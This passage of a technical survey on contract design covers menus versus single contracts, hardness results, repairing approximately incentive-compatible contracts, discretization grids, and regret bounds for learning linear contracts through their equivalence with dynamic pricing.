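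*Who and How?* (Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2025) studies agents with flexible hidden actions, using menus that also specify what each type should do after misreporting. This gives a complete description of the incentive-compatible menus, with a monotonicity condition that covers both private types and hidden actions.

### When one contract is enough

Under decoupling, the principal may offer a different wage schedule to every type. Such menus are rare in some of the markets for which economists designed them. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, quote Bajari and Tadelis, who reviewed construction contracts and found that most are variants of fixed-price and cost-plus contracts and that menus are not used. Gottlieb and Moreira's model gives a reason why a single contract may be best. In it, the agent is risk-neutral and has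 limited liability, and the type can affect productivity and costs in any way.

Suppose output is either high or low and the menu contains several contracts, each with a bonus for high output that is smaller than what high output is worth to the principal. The principal removes every contract except the one with the largest bonus. Every agent still participates, because payments are never negative and every type has an action that costs nothing. Each agent had already chosen the contract that paid the most for its effort, so the remaining contract can't pay more at the same effort. Agents who had chosen a smaller bonus also work harder, and the principal keeps part of the gain. The principal therefore gains nothing by offering a choice of contracts.

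With more than two outputs, the result requires every change of effort, by every type, to shift the output probabilities in the same proportions, although the size of the shift can vary. All types then agree on which of two contracts gives stronger incentives. The four-action example violates this condition because the first unit of effort replaces the null outcome with the middle one, and further effort replaces the middle outcome with the top one. This is why a menu could earn 11 in that example and a single contract only 10.

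Another example from Gottlieb and Moreira shows that a menu can lower the expected payment. With low effort, the worst of three outputs has probability 1/2 and the other two have probability 1/4 each. High effort costs the agent 1/2. It raises the probability of one better output to 1/2 and lowers that of the worst to 1/4. There are two types, and effort makes a different better output more likely for each. If each type chooses a contract that pays 2 for its own likely output, the expected payment is 1. A single contract has to pay 2 for either better output, so the expected payment is 1.5.

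The single-contract result generically survives if the probabilities are close to satisfying the condition. Risk neutrality matters more, because a contract with a small bonus gives a risk-averse agent insurance that is lost when the contract is removed. This is a large part of the difference from Chade and Swinkels, whose agents are risk-averse and have no limited liability.

### Computing the best contract or menu

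Without such conditions, the principal has to search for the best contract. Guruganesh and colleagues studied a model in which the agent's type determines each action's outcome probabilities. They proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within an arbitrarily small percentage of the optimum, whether the principal offers a single contract or a menu. This holds even with a fixed number of actions.

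Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently*, strengthened the result for menus by showing that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best menu's profit, even with four outcomes and a fixed number of actions. The best menu is easy to compute if there are only two outcomes or the number of types is fixed, while the best single contract is easy to compute for any fixed number of outcomes.

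The problem becomes easier if the principal can also use lotteries. The agent reports a type, the principal draws a contract from the distribution for that type, and the agent sees the contract before choosing an action. In the four-action example, the principal could offer type 1 a 3/4 chance of a contract that pays 14 for the top outcome and a 1/4 chance of one that pays 6. The first contract induces heavy effort and leaves the agent 4, while the second induces medium effort and leaves the agent 0. The agent's average of 3 equals what type 1 could get by pretending to be type 4. The principal's average profit rises from 11 to 11.125.

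Lotteries simplify the computation because they make the problem linear. For any contract, the principal can work out in advance which action each type would take and what expected utility it would get. A type's expected utility from any report is then the average of these utilities, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. Double deviations no longer need separate constraints, because these utilities already account for the agent's best response to each contract.

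The linear program has exponentially many variables, one for each contract in a large finite set, but only polynomially many constraints. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti solve it efficiently through its dual. Their algorithm gets as close as desired to the highest possible profit, which sometimes no menu attains exactly. The principal must be able to commit to the lottery, which may be harder in practice than computing the menu. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (2023) studies a simpler version in which the lottery determines only the agent's share of the reward. That share may exceed 1, in which case the principal pays out more than the reward.

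### One-dimensional types can be just as hard

Private costs per unit of effort looked like a promising special case because, in auction design, problems with one private number are often easy even when versions with several are hard. Alon and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for their model beyond the cases they had solved.

Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues answer no, unless P = NP. They translate any problem with general types into one where types differ only in cost per unit of effort. If the original has n actions, m outcomes and K types, the new problem has Kn + 1 actions, m + 1 outcomes and K + 1 types. They can then convert a menu or single contract that earns a given fraction of the optimum in the new problem into one that earns almost the same fraction in the original.

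The translation gives every type its own copy of each action. Any type can take any copy, so the construction has to make each type prefer its own. To do this, it scales costs, productivity and the frequency of types by factors that grow or shrink exponentially. Some agents still choose a copy meant for another type, and much of the proof deals with them.

The earlier hardness results therefore carry over to one-dimensional types. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best menu's profit. For single contracts, none can guarantee a fraction of 1/K^(1−δ) for any fixed δ between 0 and 1. Both results hold even when the type distribution is regular, meaning that pure screening would need no ironing. They don't contradict the algorithm for a fixed number of actions, because the translation multiplies the number of actions by the number of types.

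Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues also construct one-dimensional examples in which the best menu earns on the order of n times as much as the best single contract. Alon and colleagues show that this ratio can't grow faster than linearly in n. In the worst case, a single contract therefore earns far less than a menu, even though single contracts are optimal for uniform costs.

*Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) concludes from the reduction that one-dimensional private information is not enough to make contract design tractable. But the exponential scaling also makes the principal's profit in the hard examples exponentially small, so a contract that pays nothing falls only slightly short of the optimal profit in absolute terms. One-dimensional types do make the problem easier if a small absolute loss is acceptable, and *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2025)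 exploits this by grouping similar types together.

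## Replacing a continuum by a grid

The algorithms for finite problems need a list of types and a list of actions. When either is a continuum, one can choose a grid of representative types or effort levels, find the best contract for those, and offer it to the real agent, but this can lose the entire profit, however fine the grid is.

Suppose an agent can either idle or do a job that is worth 1 to the principal. The job costs the agent θ, which lies between 0 and 1. The principal divides this range into ten intervals and plans as if every agent's cost were the midpoint of its interval. If all agents have a cost of 0.46, the principal offers 0.45 for the job and expects a profit of 0.55. The agents would lose 0.01 by working, so they idle and the principal earns nothing. The offer rises to 0.455 with 100 intervals and to 0.4595 with 1,000, but the agents still turn it down.

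For these agents the contract is only ε-incentive compatible (ε-IC), meaning that the intended action is at most ε worse for the agent than the best alternative. The principal can lose a lot of profit even when ε is small. In the three-action example, payments of 0, 0 and 2.99 are ε-IC for action 3 with an ε of about 0.003, but the agent switches to action 2, which costs the principal about 1.

One response is to accept ε-IC contracts as they are. *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (2025) does this, partly because people tend to follow a principal's instructions even at a small personal loss. That is plausible for an employee who would have to work hard to find a slightly better deviation, but less so for software, since Dütting and colleagues expect in their 2024 survey that programmed AI agents will be more strictly rational than people.

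### Sharing the margin with the agent

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020), in *The Complexity of Contracts*, show how to turn any ε-IC contract into one that is exactly incentive compatible. The principal replaces each payment tⱼ by

tⱼ + α(rⱼ − tⱼ),

which gives the agent a small share α of the principal's margin on every outcome. The new payments are still nonnegative, because each is a weighted average of the old payment and the reward. An agent who was nearly indifferent between two actions now leans towards the one that earns the principal more.

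The proof takes two inequalities. Let i be the intended action and k the action that the agent takes under the new contract, and write Tᵢ for the expected payment from action i under the old one. The old contract is ε-IC for i, and k is the agent's best response to the new contract, so

Tᵢ − cᵢ ≥ Tₖ − cₖ − ε,

Tₖ + α(Rₖ − Tₖ) − cₖ ≥ Tᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Tᵢ) − cᵢ.

Adding them cancels the costs and most of the payments, and leaves

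Rₖ − Tₖ ≥ Rᵢ − Tᵢ − ε/α.

The principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of the margin on the left, so if the original profit is at most 1, it falls by at most ε/α + α. A larger α protects better against deviations but gives up more of the margin. Setting α = √ε makes the two terms equal and limits the loss to 2√ε.

The agent need not return to the intended action. The proof only shows that whatever the agent does instead is nearly as profitable.

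With payments of 0, 0 and 2.99, a share of 0.0034 is enough to make the agent choose action 3 again, and the principal earns 3.50. A principal who knew only ε would choose a share of √ε, about 0.058, and earn 3.31. This is less than the 3.5 from the optimal contract but much more than the 2.5 without the repair.

A better proof could not remove the square root from the loss, as the following example shows. A task is worth 1 if it succeeds. The agent can reach a success probability of 1/4 for free, and beyond that the marginal cost of raising the probability a is 1 − 1/(4a). An agent with a share β then chooses a = 1/(4(1 − β)), so the principal earns exactly 1/4 from every share up to 3/4. But an agent willing to give up ε = 0.0002 would work to a probability of 0.26 without pay, and the principal would earn 0.26. Any method that makes this contract fully incentive compatible must therefore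 lose 0.01, which is about fifty times ε.

No repair can guarantee a fixed percentage of the original profit either. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, rescaled here, a project is worth 101 to the principal and costs the agent about 99.5. The best incentive-compatible contract earns a profit of 1. If the agent is willing to give up about 0.33, less than half a percent of the project's value, profit rises by a third, to 1.33.

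Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Locally robust contracts for moral hazard*, use the same device when the principal is slightly wrong about how actions translate into output. The loss is again on the order of √ε, and they show that this is essentially the smallest worst-case loss for any modification that doesn't depend on the details of the environment. Such errors also arise when the principal estimates the probabilities from data. If every estimate is within a relative error of ε, Dütting and colleagues can compute a contract that is 4ε-IC under the true probabilities and earns the principal at least the optimum minus 5ε. Repairing the contract reduces the principal's payoff by at most another 4√ε.

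The idea appeared earlier in work on screening. In *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (2010), Madarász and Prat consider a seller who computes the best menu for a grid of types and then discounts each item in proportion to the profit it would bring. Without the discount, a buyer whose tastes differ slightly from those of the nearest grid type may switch to a far less profitable item. Their *Sellers with Misspecified Models* (2017) shows that, as the model improves, the seller's loss vanishes with the discount but may not vanish without it if constraints between distant types can bind. *Hiring for An Uncertain Task* (2024) applies the two inequalities above, averaged over what the agent doesn't know, to a principal who also controls the agent's information about the task.

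### A grid of cost types

Bernasconi and colleagues build their algorithm for a continuum of cost types on this repair. An agent of type θ pays θ for each unit of effort, and types, efforts and rewards all lie between 0 and 1. The principal knows the distribution of types, which need not be smooth. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Cut the interval of types into pieces of width δ and move all the probability in each piece to its midpoint.
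2. Find the best single contract t for these 1/δ types.
3. Offer the real agent the repaired contract t + α(r − t).

Two types in the same piece get the same expected payment from any action, so they can rank two actions differently only because their costs differ. The cost difference between the two actions changes by at most δ from one type to the other. The midpoint type's best response is therefore δ-IC for every type in the piece, however large the payments are.

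If every real agent copied the midpoint of its piece, the contract t would earn exactly what the principal calculated on the grid. Copying is δ-IC, so the repaired contract earns at least that amount minus (δ/α + α).

It remains to show that the best profit on the grid isn't far below the true optimum. In the job example, if all agents had a cost of 0.41, the principal could earn 0.59, but the best profit on the ten-piece grid would be 0.55. The proof bounds this difference by starting with a contract that is optimal for the real types, or nearly optimal if no optimum exists. It then assigns each piece the most profitable action that any of its types takes. This action is δ-IC for the midpoint, so a repaired version of the contract would earn at least the optimum minus (δ/α + α) on the grid. The best grid contract does at least as well. The principal never has to compute this second repair,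 because it is used only in the proof.

The total loss is thus at most 2(δ/α + α), or 4√δ when α = √δ. With 100 types, δ is 0.01 and the bound is 0.4, which is weak when rewards are at most 1. With 10,000 types, the bound is 0.04. To guarantee a loss of at most η, the principal needs δ = η²/16, or 16/η² types. Bernasconi and colleagues state their theorem with 1/η in the exponent of the running time, but their argument gives an exponent on the order of 1/η².

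No type is further than δ/2 from its midpoint, so we can replace δ by δ/2 in both halves of the proof. Setting α = √(δ/2) then lowers the bound slightly, to about 2.8√δ, or 0.028 with 10,000 types.

Finding the best contract for the grid is the slow part. As in the previous section, the principal can solve one linear program for each assignment of actions to types that gives lower-cost types at least as much work as higher-cost ones. With 100 types, there are 5,151 such assignments for three actions and about 5 × 10²¹ for 20. When there are many actions and outcomes, the known algorithms take time exponential in the number of types, which makes 10,000 types infeasible.

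A much coarser grid is enough if the types are spread out. Suppose their density is at most b and payments are at most 1. Under any contract, the types that choose a given action form an interval, so n actions create at most n − 1 borders. In a piece without a border, all types choose the same action as the midpoint. A piece with a border holds at most bδ of the probability, and the principal's profit from any agent lies between −1 and 1. The grid's estimate of any contract's profit is therefore off by at most 2bnδ, and the best grid contract, without any repair, falls short of the optimum by at most 4bnδ. With uniform types, three actions and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.12 instead of 0.4.

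Unlike 4√δ, this second bound grows with the number of actions. It also does not hold for distributions like the one in the job example, where all agents have the same cost. However, it limits the error in both directions. The repair guarantees the principal only a minimum profit, and the actual profit may be much higher, so the repair is unsuitable for estimating a contract's profit. Bernasconi and colleagues need such estimates when the principal has to learn the distribution of types.

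They also expect their algorithm to extend fairly easily to menus of contracts. The two inequalities still hold if i and k each stand for a pair of contract and action, because the principal can give the agent the same share of the margin in every contract on the menu.

### Set cover and the price of precision

The algorithm is an additive polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS), meaning that for any fixed error η, it runs in time polynomial in the number of actions and outcomes. A fully polynomial scheme (FPTAS) would also run in time polynomial in 1/η, so higher precision would remain practical. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no such scheme exists unless P = NP.

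The set cover problem can be translated into a contract design problem. Set cover is the NP-hard problem of deciding, given M sets whose members come from N elements, whether some k of the sets together contain every element. Each set becomes an outcome, and paying for that outcome corresponds to selecting the set. Each element i becomes a type with cost i/N per unit of effort. For every set that contains element i, there is an action designed for type i that sometimes produces the set's outcome and sometimes earns the principal a reward.

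All types have access to all actions, so the construction has to make each type prefer the ones designed for it. The action for element j produces its set's outcome with probability proportional to 1/(2j) and takes effort proportional to 1/(4j²). If the principal pays 1/N for that outcome, type i's utility is proportional to

1/(2j) − i/(4j²),

which is highest at j = i. Each action also has a slightly easier copy that never earns a reward. When the principal pays only for set outcomes, type i prefers the original to the copy exactly if the payment is at least 1/N, so the principal can't select a set at a discount.

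Under such payments, every type takes an action designed for it only if the selected sets cover all the elements. If they leave out a type's element, that type earns the principal less, because it either takes an action designed for another element or does no useful work. To make the principal prefer a small cover, the construction adds a type with no cost of effort. This type takes an action that occasionally produces each set's outcome, so each selected set increases the type's expected pay.

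If k sets are enough, the principal can earn a known amount ℓ. If not, Bernasconi and colleagues show that no contract earns more than ℓ − 1/(N¹⁵M). An algorithm with an error below this gap could therefore be used to decide whether k sets are enough. The gap is only polynomially small, so an FPTAS would make this possible in polynomial time.

With ten elements and ten sets, the gap is 10⁻¹⁶. The theorem therefore does not rule out fast algorithms for an error of 1%. It is also compatible with a better scheme than the one above, such as one whose running time is a fixed power of the number of actions and outcomes, multiplied by a factor exponential in 1/η.

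If types can differ in arbitrary ways, even a PTAS is impossible unless P = NP, because agents whose descriptions look similar may respond to quite different incentives. So no efficient translation from general to one-dimensional types, such as those in the previous section, can preserve absolute errors, since it would turn the PTAS for one-dimensional types into one for general types.

### A grid of effort levels

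The same reasoning works for a grid of efforts when the principal knows the agent's type, but it requires assumptions about how costs and outcomes change with effort. Let effort range from 0 to 1, with grid points spaced h apart and including both ends. Suppose that changing effort by x changes its cost by at most Lx and shifts at most Kx of probability between outcomes, and that rewards and payments lie between 0 and 1.

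Moving from any effort to the nearest grid point then changes the agent's utility by at most

ε = (K + L)h/2.

The agent's best response on the grid is therefore ε-IC among all efforts, and the repair with α = √ε loses at most 2√ε. As with types, the principal also has to compare the grid's best profit with the true optimum. Rounding the effort under the optimal contract to the nearest grid point lowers profit by at most Kh, and making the result incentive compatible on the grid lowers it by up to another 2√ε. The total loss is at most 4√ε + Kh.

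The cap on payments is necessary here, unlike in the first bound for types. Effort changes the probability of being paid, so with an enormous bonus for a rare outcome, a tiny change in effort would cause a large change in expected pay.

In the success-or-failure task with cost a²/2, both K and L are 1, so ε equals h. Guaranteeing a loss of at most about 0.04 then requires some 10,000 effort levels. This calculation ignores that the agent's utility is flat at its peak. If the best effort lies between two grid points, moving to the nearer one lowers the agent's utility by at most h²/8, and if it lies at an end of the range, it is already on the grid. Using this smaller ε reduces the bound to about 2.4h, so about 60 levels are enough for the same guarantee.

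Even this bound is pessimistic for such a simple task. With eleven levels, the best share for the grid problem is 0.45. The agent would then choose an effort of 0.5, and the principal would earn 0.275. The real agent chooses 0.45, so the principal earns 0.2475. The predicted profit is about 10% too high, but even without any repair the contract earns only 1% less than the true optimum of 0.25.

An effort grid also takes less computation than a type grid, because when the type is known, only one linear program is needed per effort level. If types are continuous as well, ε includes the sum of the errors from both grids, and the running time is again exponential in the number of types in the grid.

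None of these bounds applies to the risk-averse agents in Azevedo and Wolff's solver, which also puts effort on a grid. The proof of the repair assumes that the agent's utility is linear in pay, so that the expected payments cancel when the inequalities are added.

For linear contracts, the principal does not need to discretize effort. Klimm and colleagues instead put the grid on the agent's share β and compute the agent's response to each share directly. A higher β never lowers the expected reward, so rounding β up to the next grid point loses the principal only a small part of its own share, 1 − β. If 1 − β shrinks by the same factor from each grid point to the next, the grid therefore guarantees a fixed percentage of the best profit. With quadratic costs, Klimm and colleagues prove that the principal never needs to give the agent a share above 1/2, and that 140 grid points guarantee 99%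 of the best profit, regardless of how many activities the agent divides effort among.

For other convex costs, a computer may only be able to find the agent's response approximately. Klimm and colleagues then raise each share slightly, which they relate to the repair by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen. In a linear contract, giving the agent a share α of the principal's margin raises β to β + α(1 − β).

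## Dynamic pricing and the learning of linear contracts

Most of the methods so far assume that the principal knows the costs, the outcome probabilities or the distribution of types. A principal who knows none of these has to offer contracts, watch the results and adjust. The simplest problem of this kind is dynamic pricing, in which a seller with unlimited copies of a good, such as a song, posts a price between 0 and 1 for each new buyer. The buyer buys a copy if it is worth at least that price to them, and the seller sees only whether a sale happened. A sale at 0.30 shows that the buyer would have paid at least 0.30, but not how much more.

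Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton analysed this problem in 2003 in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*. The IEEE Computer Society's Test of Time 2003 Award credits them with starting the study of learning from posted prices. They measured regret, the amount by which the seller's revenue from T buyers falls short of what the best fixed price would earn. If all buyers have the same value, the lowest achievable regret grows like log log T. If each value is drawn at random from one distribution and the revenue curve has a smooth single peak, it grows like √T. If the values can form any sequence, it grows like T^(2/3). The last two rates leave out logarithmic factors.

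### When every buyer has the same value

A seller trying to learn a single unknown value v loses all of v whenever a buyer refuses an offer, but loses only the difference between v and the price when an offer is slightly too low. Kleinberg and Leighton's seller therefore approaches v from below, even though repeated halving would locate it quickly. If v lies in an interval of width Δ, the seller starts near the low end and raises the price by Δ² at a time until a buyer refuses.

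*Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018) gives a short proof that this works. The seller loses at most Δ on each sale and makes at most 1/Δ sales within the interval, so these losses total at most 1. The seller also loses at most 1 from the refusal. The value then lies in an interval of width Δ², and the seller starts again with smaller steps.

The interval widths start at 1/2 and shrink to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and then about one four-billionth. With a million buyers, the seller can stop searching once the width is below one millionth, because charging the low end of the interval then loses less than 1 in total over the remaining rounds. This takes five phases, so total regret is at most about a dozen. A trillion buyers would require one more phase.

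*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) cites Kleinberg and Leighton's proof that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than log log T, even if the buyer responds truthfully. Buyers who plan ahead can make regret much larger, as a later section explains.

### A grid of prices

When buyers' values vary, the seller learns a price's average revenue only to within about 1/√N after N offers at that price. The seller can still limit the search to K evenly spaced prices, which makes this a bandit problem with K options. If each price is tried about T/K times over T rounds, its average revenue remains uncertain by about √(K/T). Choosing the wrong one of two prices whose average revenues differ by that much loses about √(K/T) per round, or √(KT) over T rounds. Standard bandit algorithms achieve this total loss, up to logarithmic factors.

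The best price may lie between two grid points. Rounding it down costs at most 1/K per round, because everyone who would have bought at the best price also buys at the lower one. Total regret is therefore of the order

√(KT) + T/K.

The two terms are equal when K = T^(1/3), and each is then T^(2/3). With a million buyers, the seller should therefore use about 100 prices. The seller then loses on the order of 10,000 by trying inferior prices and up to another 10,000 because the grid is coarse. With ten prices, the loss from the coarse grid could reach 100,000. With 1,000 prices, the loss from trying inferior ones would grow to about 32,000.

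Rounding down is safe for each buyer separately, so this argument works whether or not the values come from a distribution, and only the bandit algorithm changes. According to *Learning the Demand Curve in Posted-Price Digital Goods Auctions*, Kleinberg and Leighton analysed UCB1 for random values, which always tries the price that could plausibly earn the most revenue given the data so far. For arbitrary sequences, Blum and colleagues used EXP3, which chooses prices at random but favours those that have done well.

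If the revenue curve has a smooth peak, fewer prices are enough. For uniform values, revenue is p(1 − p), and a price that misses the peak at 1/2 by x loses x² per round. The best price on a grid of K prices therefore loses only about T/K² over T rounds.

The seller also loses less while trying the prices, because most of them are clearly worse and can soon be dropped. A price i steps from the peak loses about g = (i/K)² per round. Detecting a loss of g takes about 1/g² trials, up to a logarithm, so the seller loses about 1/g = K²/i² on that price before dropping it. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 2, the total loss from these trials is on the order of K². The loss from using a grid is T/K², and the two losses are equal when K = T^(1/4), where each is √T. With a million buyers, this means about 32 prices and regret on the order of 1,000.

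These figures ignore the logarithm in the cost of trials. Including it favours coarser grids, with about 16 prices for a smooth peak and 42 in the general case. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) reports Kleinberg and Leighton's bound for random values as C√(T log T), where C depends on the distribution. With C = 1 and a million buyers, the bound is about 3,700. Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower order than √T.

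Without a smooth peak, T^(2/3) is the best possible rate. Suppose revenue is almost the same at every price, except that it is 0.01 higher somewhere in one of 100 narrow ranges. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 10,000 offers, so checking all the ranges takes about a million. A seller with a million buyers will therefore often miss the right range and lose about 0.01 per round. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* uses similar examples for contracts, with continuously distributed cost types. So a continuum of types doesn't speed up learning unless the curve is also smooth around its peak.

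### A share of the reward as a price

Zuo shows that learning a linear contract can be exactly the same problem as learning a price. In the earlier success-or-failure task, effort a is also the probability of success and has a convex cost c(a). If the agent's share is β, the principal keeps p = 1 − β, and the condition for the agent's best response, c′(a) = β, becomes c′(a) = 1 − p. The effort that satisfies this condition, A(p), falls as p rises.

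The principal observes a success with probability A(p) and has an expected profit of p·A(p). A seller who charges p observes a sale with probability D(p), the share of buyers with values of at least p, and has an expected revenue of p·D(p). If A and D are the same function, the two problems have the same feedback and payoffs at every p.

The translation also works in the other direction. For any demand curve that falls continuously from 1 to 0, define the agent's marginal cost as

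c′(a) = 1 − D⁻¹(a),

where D⁻¹(a) is the price at which a share a of buyers would buy. Since D falls, this marginal cost rises with effort, so the cost function is convex and the agent's response reproduces the demand curve. An algorithm for either problem therefore has exactly the same regret in the other.

For uniform values, D(p) = 1 − p and the formula gives c′(a) = a, so the cost is a²/2. The principal's profit, β(1 − β), then has the same form as the seller's revenue, p(1 − p).

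Demand curves with jumps also correspond to contract problems. Suppose that values of 0, 1/2 and 1 are equally likely, as in an earlier example. The corresponding agent can reach a success probability of 1/3 at no cost. Each additional unit of probability costs 1/2 up to 2/3, and 1 beyond that. At a share of 1/2, the agent goes up to 2/3 and the principal earns 1/3, the same as the seller earned at a price of 1/2. At a slightly smaller share, the agent stops at 1/3, just as a slightly higher price loses the buyers with a value of 1/2.

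Zuo uses the equivalence to apply Kleinberg and Leighton's bounds for random values to linear contracts. Whatever strategy the principal uses, regret is at least of order √T for some distribution of cost functions. If profit has a unique peak and a negative second derivative, an algorithm achieves regret of order √(T log T). The cost a²/2 satisfies this condition, since profit is then β(1 − β), whose second derivative is −2.

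In this translation, a single agent corresponds to a population of buyers. The seller is uncertain about a sale because buyers differ, while the principal is uncertain about success because the same effort sometimes fails. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* treats task pricing as a special case, in which the principal offers a payment for a job and a worker accepts if the payment covers a private cost. The randomness then comes from the workers' types, as it does with buyers. A problem can also combine both sources of uncertainty.

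### Why overpaying is safer

The grid argument for prices relied on a lower price never losing a buyer. For linear contracts, the corresponding fact is that a higher share never lowers the expected reward. Suppose an agent chooses an action with expected reward R and cost c at share β, and one with R′ and c′ at a higher share β′. Each choice is optimal at its own share, so

βR − c ≥ βR′ − c′ and β′R′ − c′ ≥ β′R − c.

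Adding these inequalities gives (β′ − β)(R′ − R) ≥ 0, so R′ is at least R. This holds for every type, so it also holds for the average over types.

If the principal raises the share from β to β + ε, expected reward doesn't fall, and the principal gives up an extra fraction ε of it. Profit therefore falls by at most ε if rewards are at most 1. There is no similar limit when the share goes down, because expected reward can jump down. Functions with this property are called one-sided Lipschitz. In the three-action example, raising the share from 0.50 to 0.51 reduces profit by 0.06, while lowering it to 0.49 reduces profit by 0.96.

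This one-sided bound is enough to justify searching over a grid of shares. If grid points are ε apart, some point lies at most ε above the best share and earns almost as much. Dütting and colleagues call this the safe direction. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* combines such a grid with a standard bandit algorithm and achieves regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, types or outcomes, all of which may be infinite. An earlier bound by Ho and colleagues, who introduced the problem of learning contracts, grew with the square root of the number of outcomes.

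With a linear contract, profit can jump up as the share rises but can fall only at a limited rate, so the shares just above the best one are nearly as good. If profit could also jump down, regret could grow in proportion to T. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a profit function that is positive only on one tiny interval, which no algorithm can reliably find if it can be arbitrarily small.

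### Why the published rates differ

Published rates for learning linear contracts range from log log T to T^(2/3) because they rest on different assumptions about the agent and about what the principal sees.

*The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* proves a lower bound of T^(2/3), which matches its algorithm's guarantee. Bacchiocchi and colleagues point out that the bad examples behind this bound need a number of actions that grows like T^(1/3), or about 100 actions for a million rounds. Each action is the agent's best response on a narrow range of shares, and one range is slightly better than the rest, as in the pricing example with 100 ranges. Zuo calls the construction "somewhat contrived".

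If the agent has only n actions, profit is piecewise linear with at most n pieces. Bacchiocchi and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √(nT), up to logarithmic factors, and show that this rate is the best possible when n is at most T^(1/3). When n equals T^(1/3), √(nT) equals T^(2/3), so the two results agree. With d types of agent, there are up to nd pieces and the bound becomes √(ndT).

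Their algorithm works in epochs and doesn't try to find every jump, because locating a very small one takes many rounds and gains little. In the first epoch, it uses a kind of binary search to find only the large jumps in expected reward. It then estimates the best profit available, discards shares that can't reach it, and searches the rest for jumps half as large. In the three-action example, once the principal knows that a share of 1/4 earns 3, the algorithm can safely discard every share above 4/7, because the principal would keep less than 3 there even if the top outcome were certain. Discarding these shares saves rounds in later epochs, where the smaller jumps take longer to detect.

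The same algorithm applies to a seller whose buyers have n possible values, and to a bidder in a first-price auction whose rivals' highest bid takes n possible values. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* had given a regret bound of √(nT) plus a term that becomes very large when two neighbouring values are close together. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that the extra term is unnecessary.

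Zuo's rate of √T allows infinitely many actions but requires a smooth peak, so the number of actions alone is a poor measure of how hard learning is. With the cost a²/2 and 1,000 evenly spaced effort levels, for example, the jumps are so small that the principal could treat profit as smooth and lose little. The hard cases have about T^(1/3) jumps large enough to matter, and the best share is hard to distinguish from many that are nearly as good. Such cases can also arise with continuous effort, because for any continuous demand curve, even one with bumps, there is a convex cost function that reproduces it.

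The principal can achieve far lower regret when she sees expected profit instead of a single random outcome. *Optimal No-Regret Learning for One-Sided Lipschitz Functions* (Duetting, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2023) achieves regret of order log log T in this case, however many jumps there are. A firm comes close to seeing expected profit if it offers the same share to thousands of agents at once and looks only at the average. Kleinberg and Leighton's case of identical buyers is also free of noise, since each price either always sells or never does. Their lower bound for that case shows that log log T is the best possible order here too.

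The table gives the orders for a million rounds, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| assumption | order of regret | for T = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none on actions or types | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 actions, 4 types | √(ndT) | 3,500 |
| 3 actions, 1 type | √(nT) | 1,700 |
| smooth single peak | √T | 1,000 |
| principal sees expected profit | log log T | a few |

In some pricing problems, demand is smooth except for a few jumps. Bacchiocchi and colleagues report that an algorithm by Boer and Keskin has regret of order √T·log T when demand is constant between jumps, and that it also handles demand that varies continuously between them. The constant in the regret bound depends on the demand curve, and the seller has to know in advance how many jumps there are and how small the smallest one is. If values follow a regular distribution, which needs no ironing, revenue has a single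 peak and the seller can narrow an interval around it. That method fails when revenue has several peaks, as it usually does with a finite list of values.

### Prices that depend on the buyer

A seller often observes features of each buyer or product, such as a flat's size and location, before setting the price. This is called contextual pricing, and the benchmark is the best rule for turning features into prices. Values are usually continuous, since they vary with the features.

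*Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* extends the search for a single value to the case where the value is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights and no noise. Each sale or refusal rules out some combinations of weights, much as it shortened the interval in the single-value search. For a fixed number of features, regret can still grow as slowly as log log T.

Noise also slows learning here. When the feature is constant, the problem reduces to ordinary pricing with random values, so the hard examples with T^(2/3) regret still apply unless the noise makes revenue smooth around its peak. By 2025, researchers had found the same contrast for platforms that set prices for both the buyer and the seller in a trade. The platform's regret can be of order log T if both values are exact linear functions of the features and it sees how each side responds, but with noisy values the best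 possible rate is T^(2/3), up to logarithms.

Regret is higher without the linear form. Suppose the value has no noise and is only known to be a Lipschitz function of d features. The seller can divide the feature space into cells of width w and search for a price in each. There are about 1/wᵈ cells, and the seller loses a few units of revenue learning the price in each. Values within a cell differ by about w, so the seller also loses about wT over T buyers. The two losses balance at w = T^(−1/(d+1)), which gives regret of the order T^(d/(d+1)). For a million buyers, T^(d/(d+1)) is 1,000 with one feature, 10,000 with two and about 32,000 with three.

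Zuo's equivalence holds separately for each set of features. A principal who knows the features of each task can therefore use the same methods to set shares, as long as each task either succeeds or fails and effort depends on the features in the way the pricing model assumes demand does.

### Where contracts differ from prices

The log log T growth for identical buyers does not carry over to identical agents. Under the equivalence, buyers with a single value v correspond to an agent for whom effort a costs (1 − v)a. As in the earlier example with linear costs, this agent makes either no effort or the maximum effort, which always succeeds, so one failure shows that the share was too low. The same inference isn't valid for an ordinary agent, who sometimes fails after working hard.

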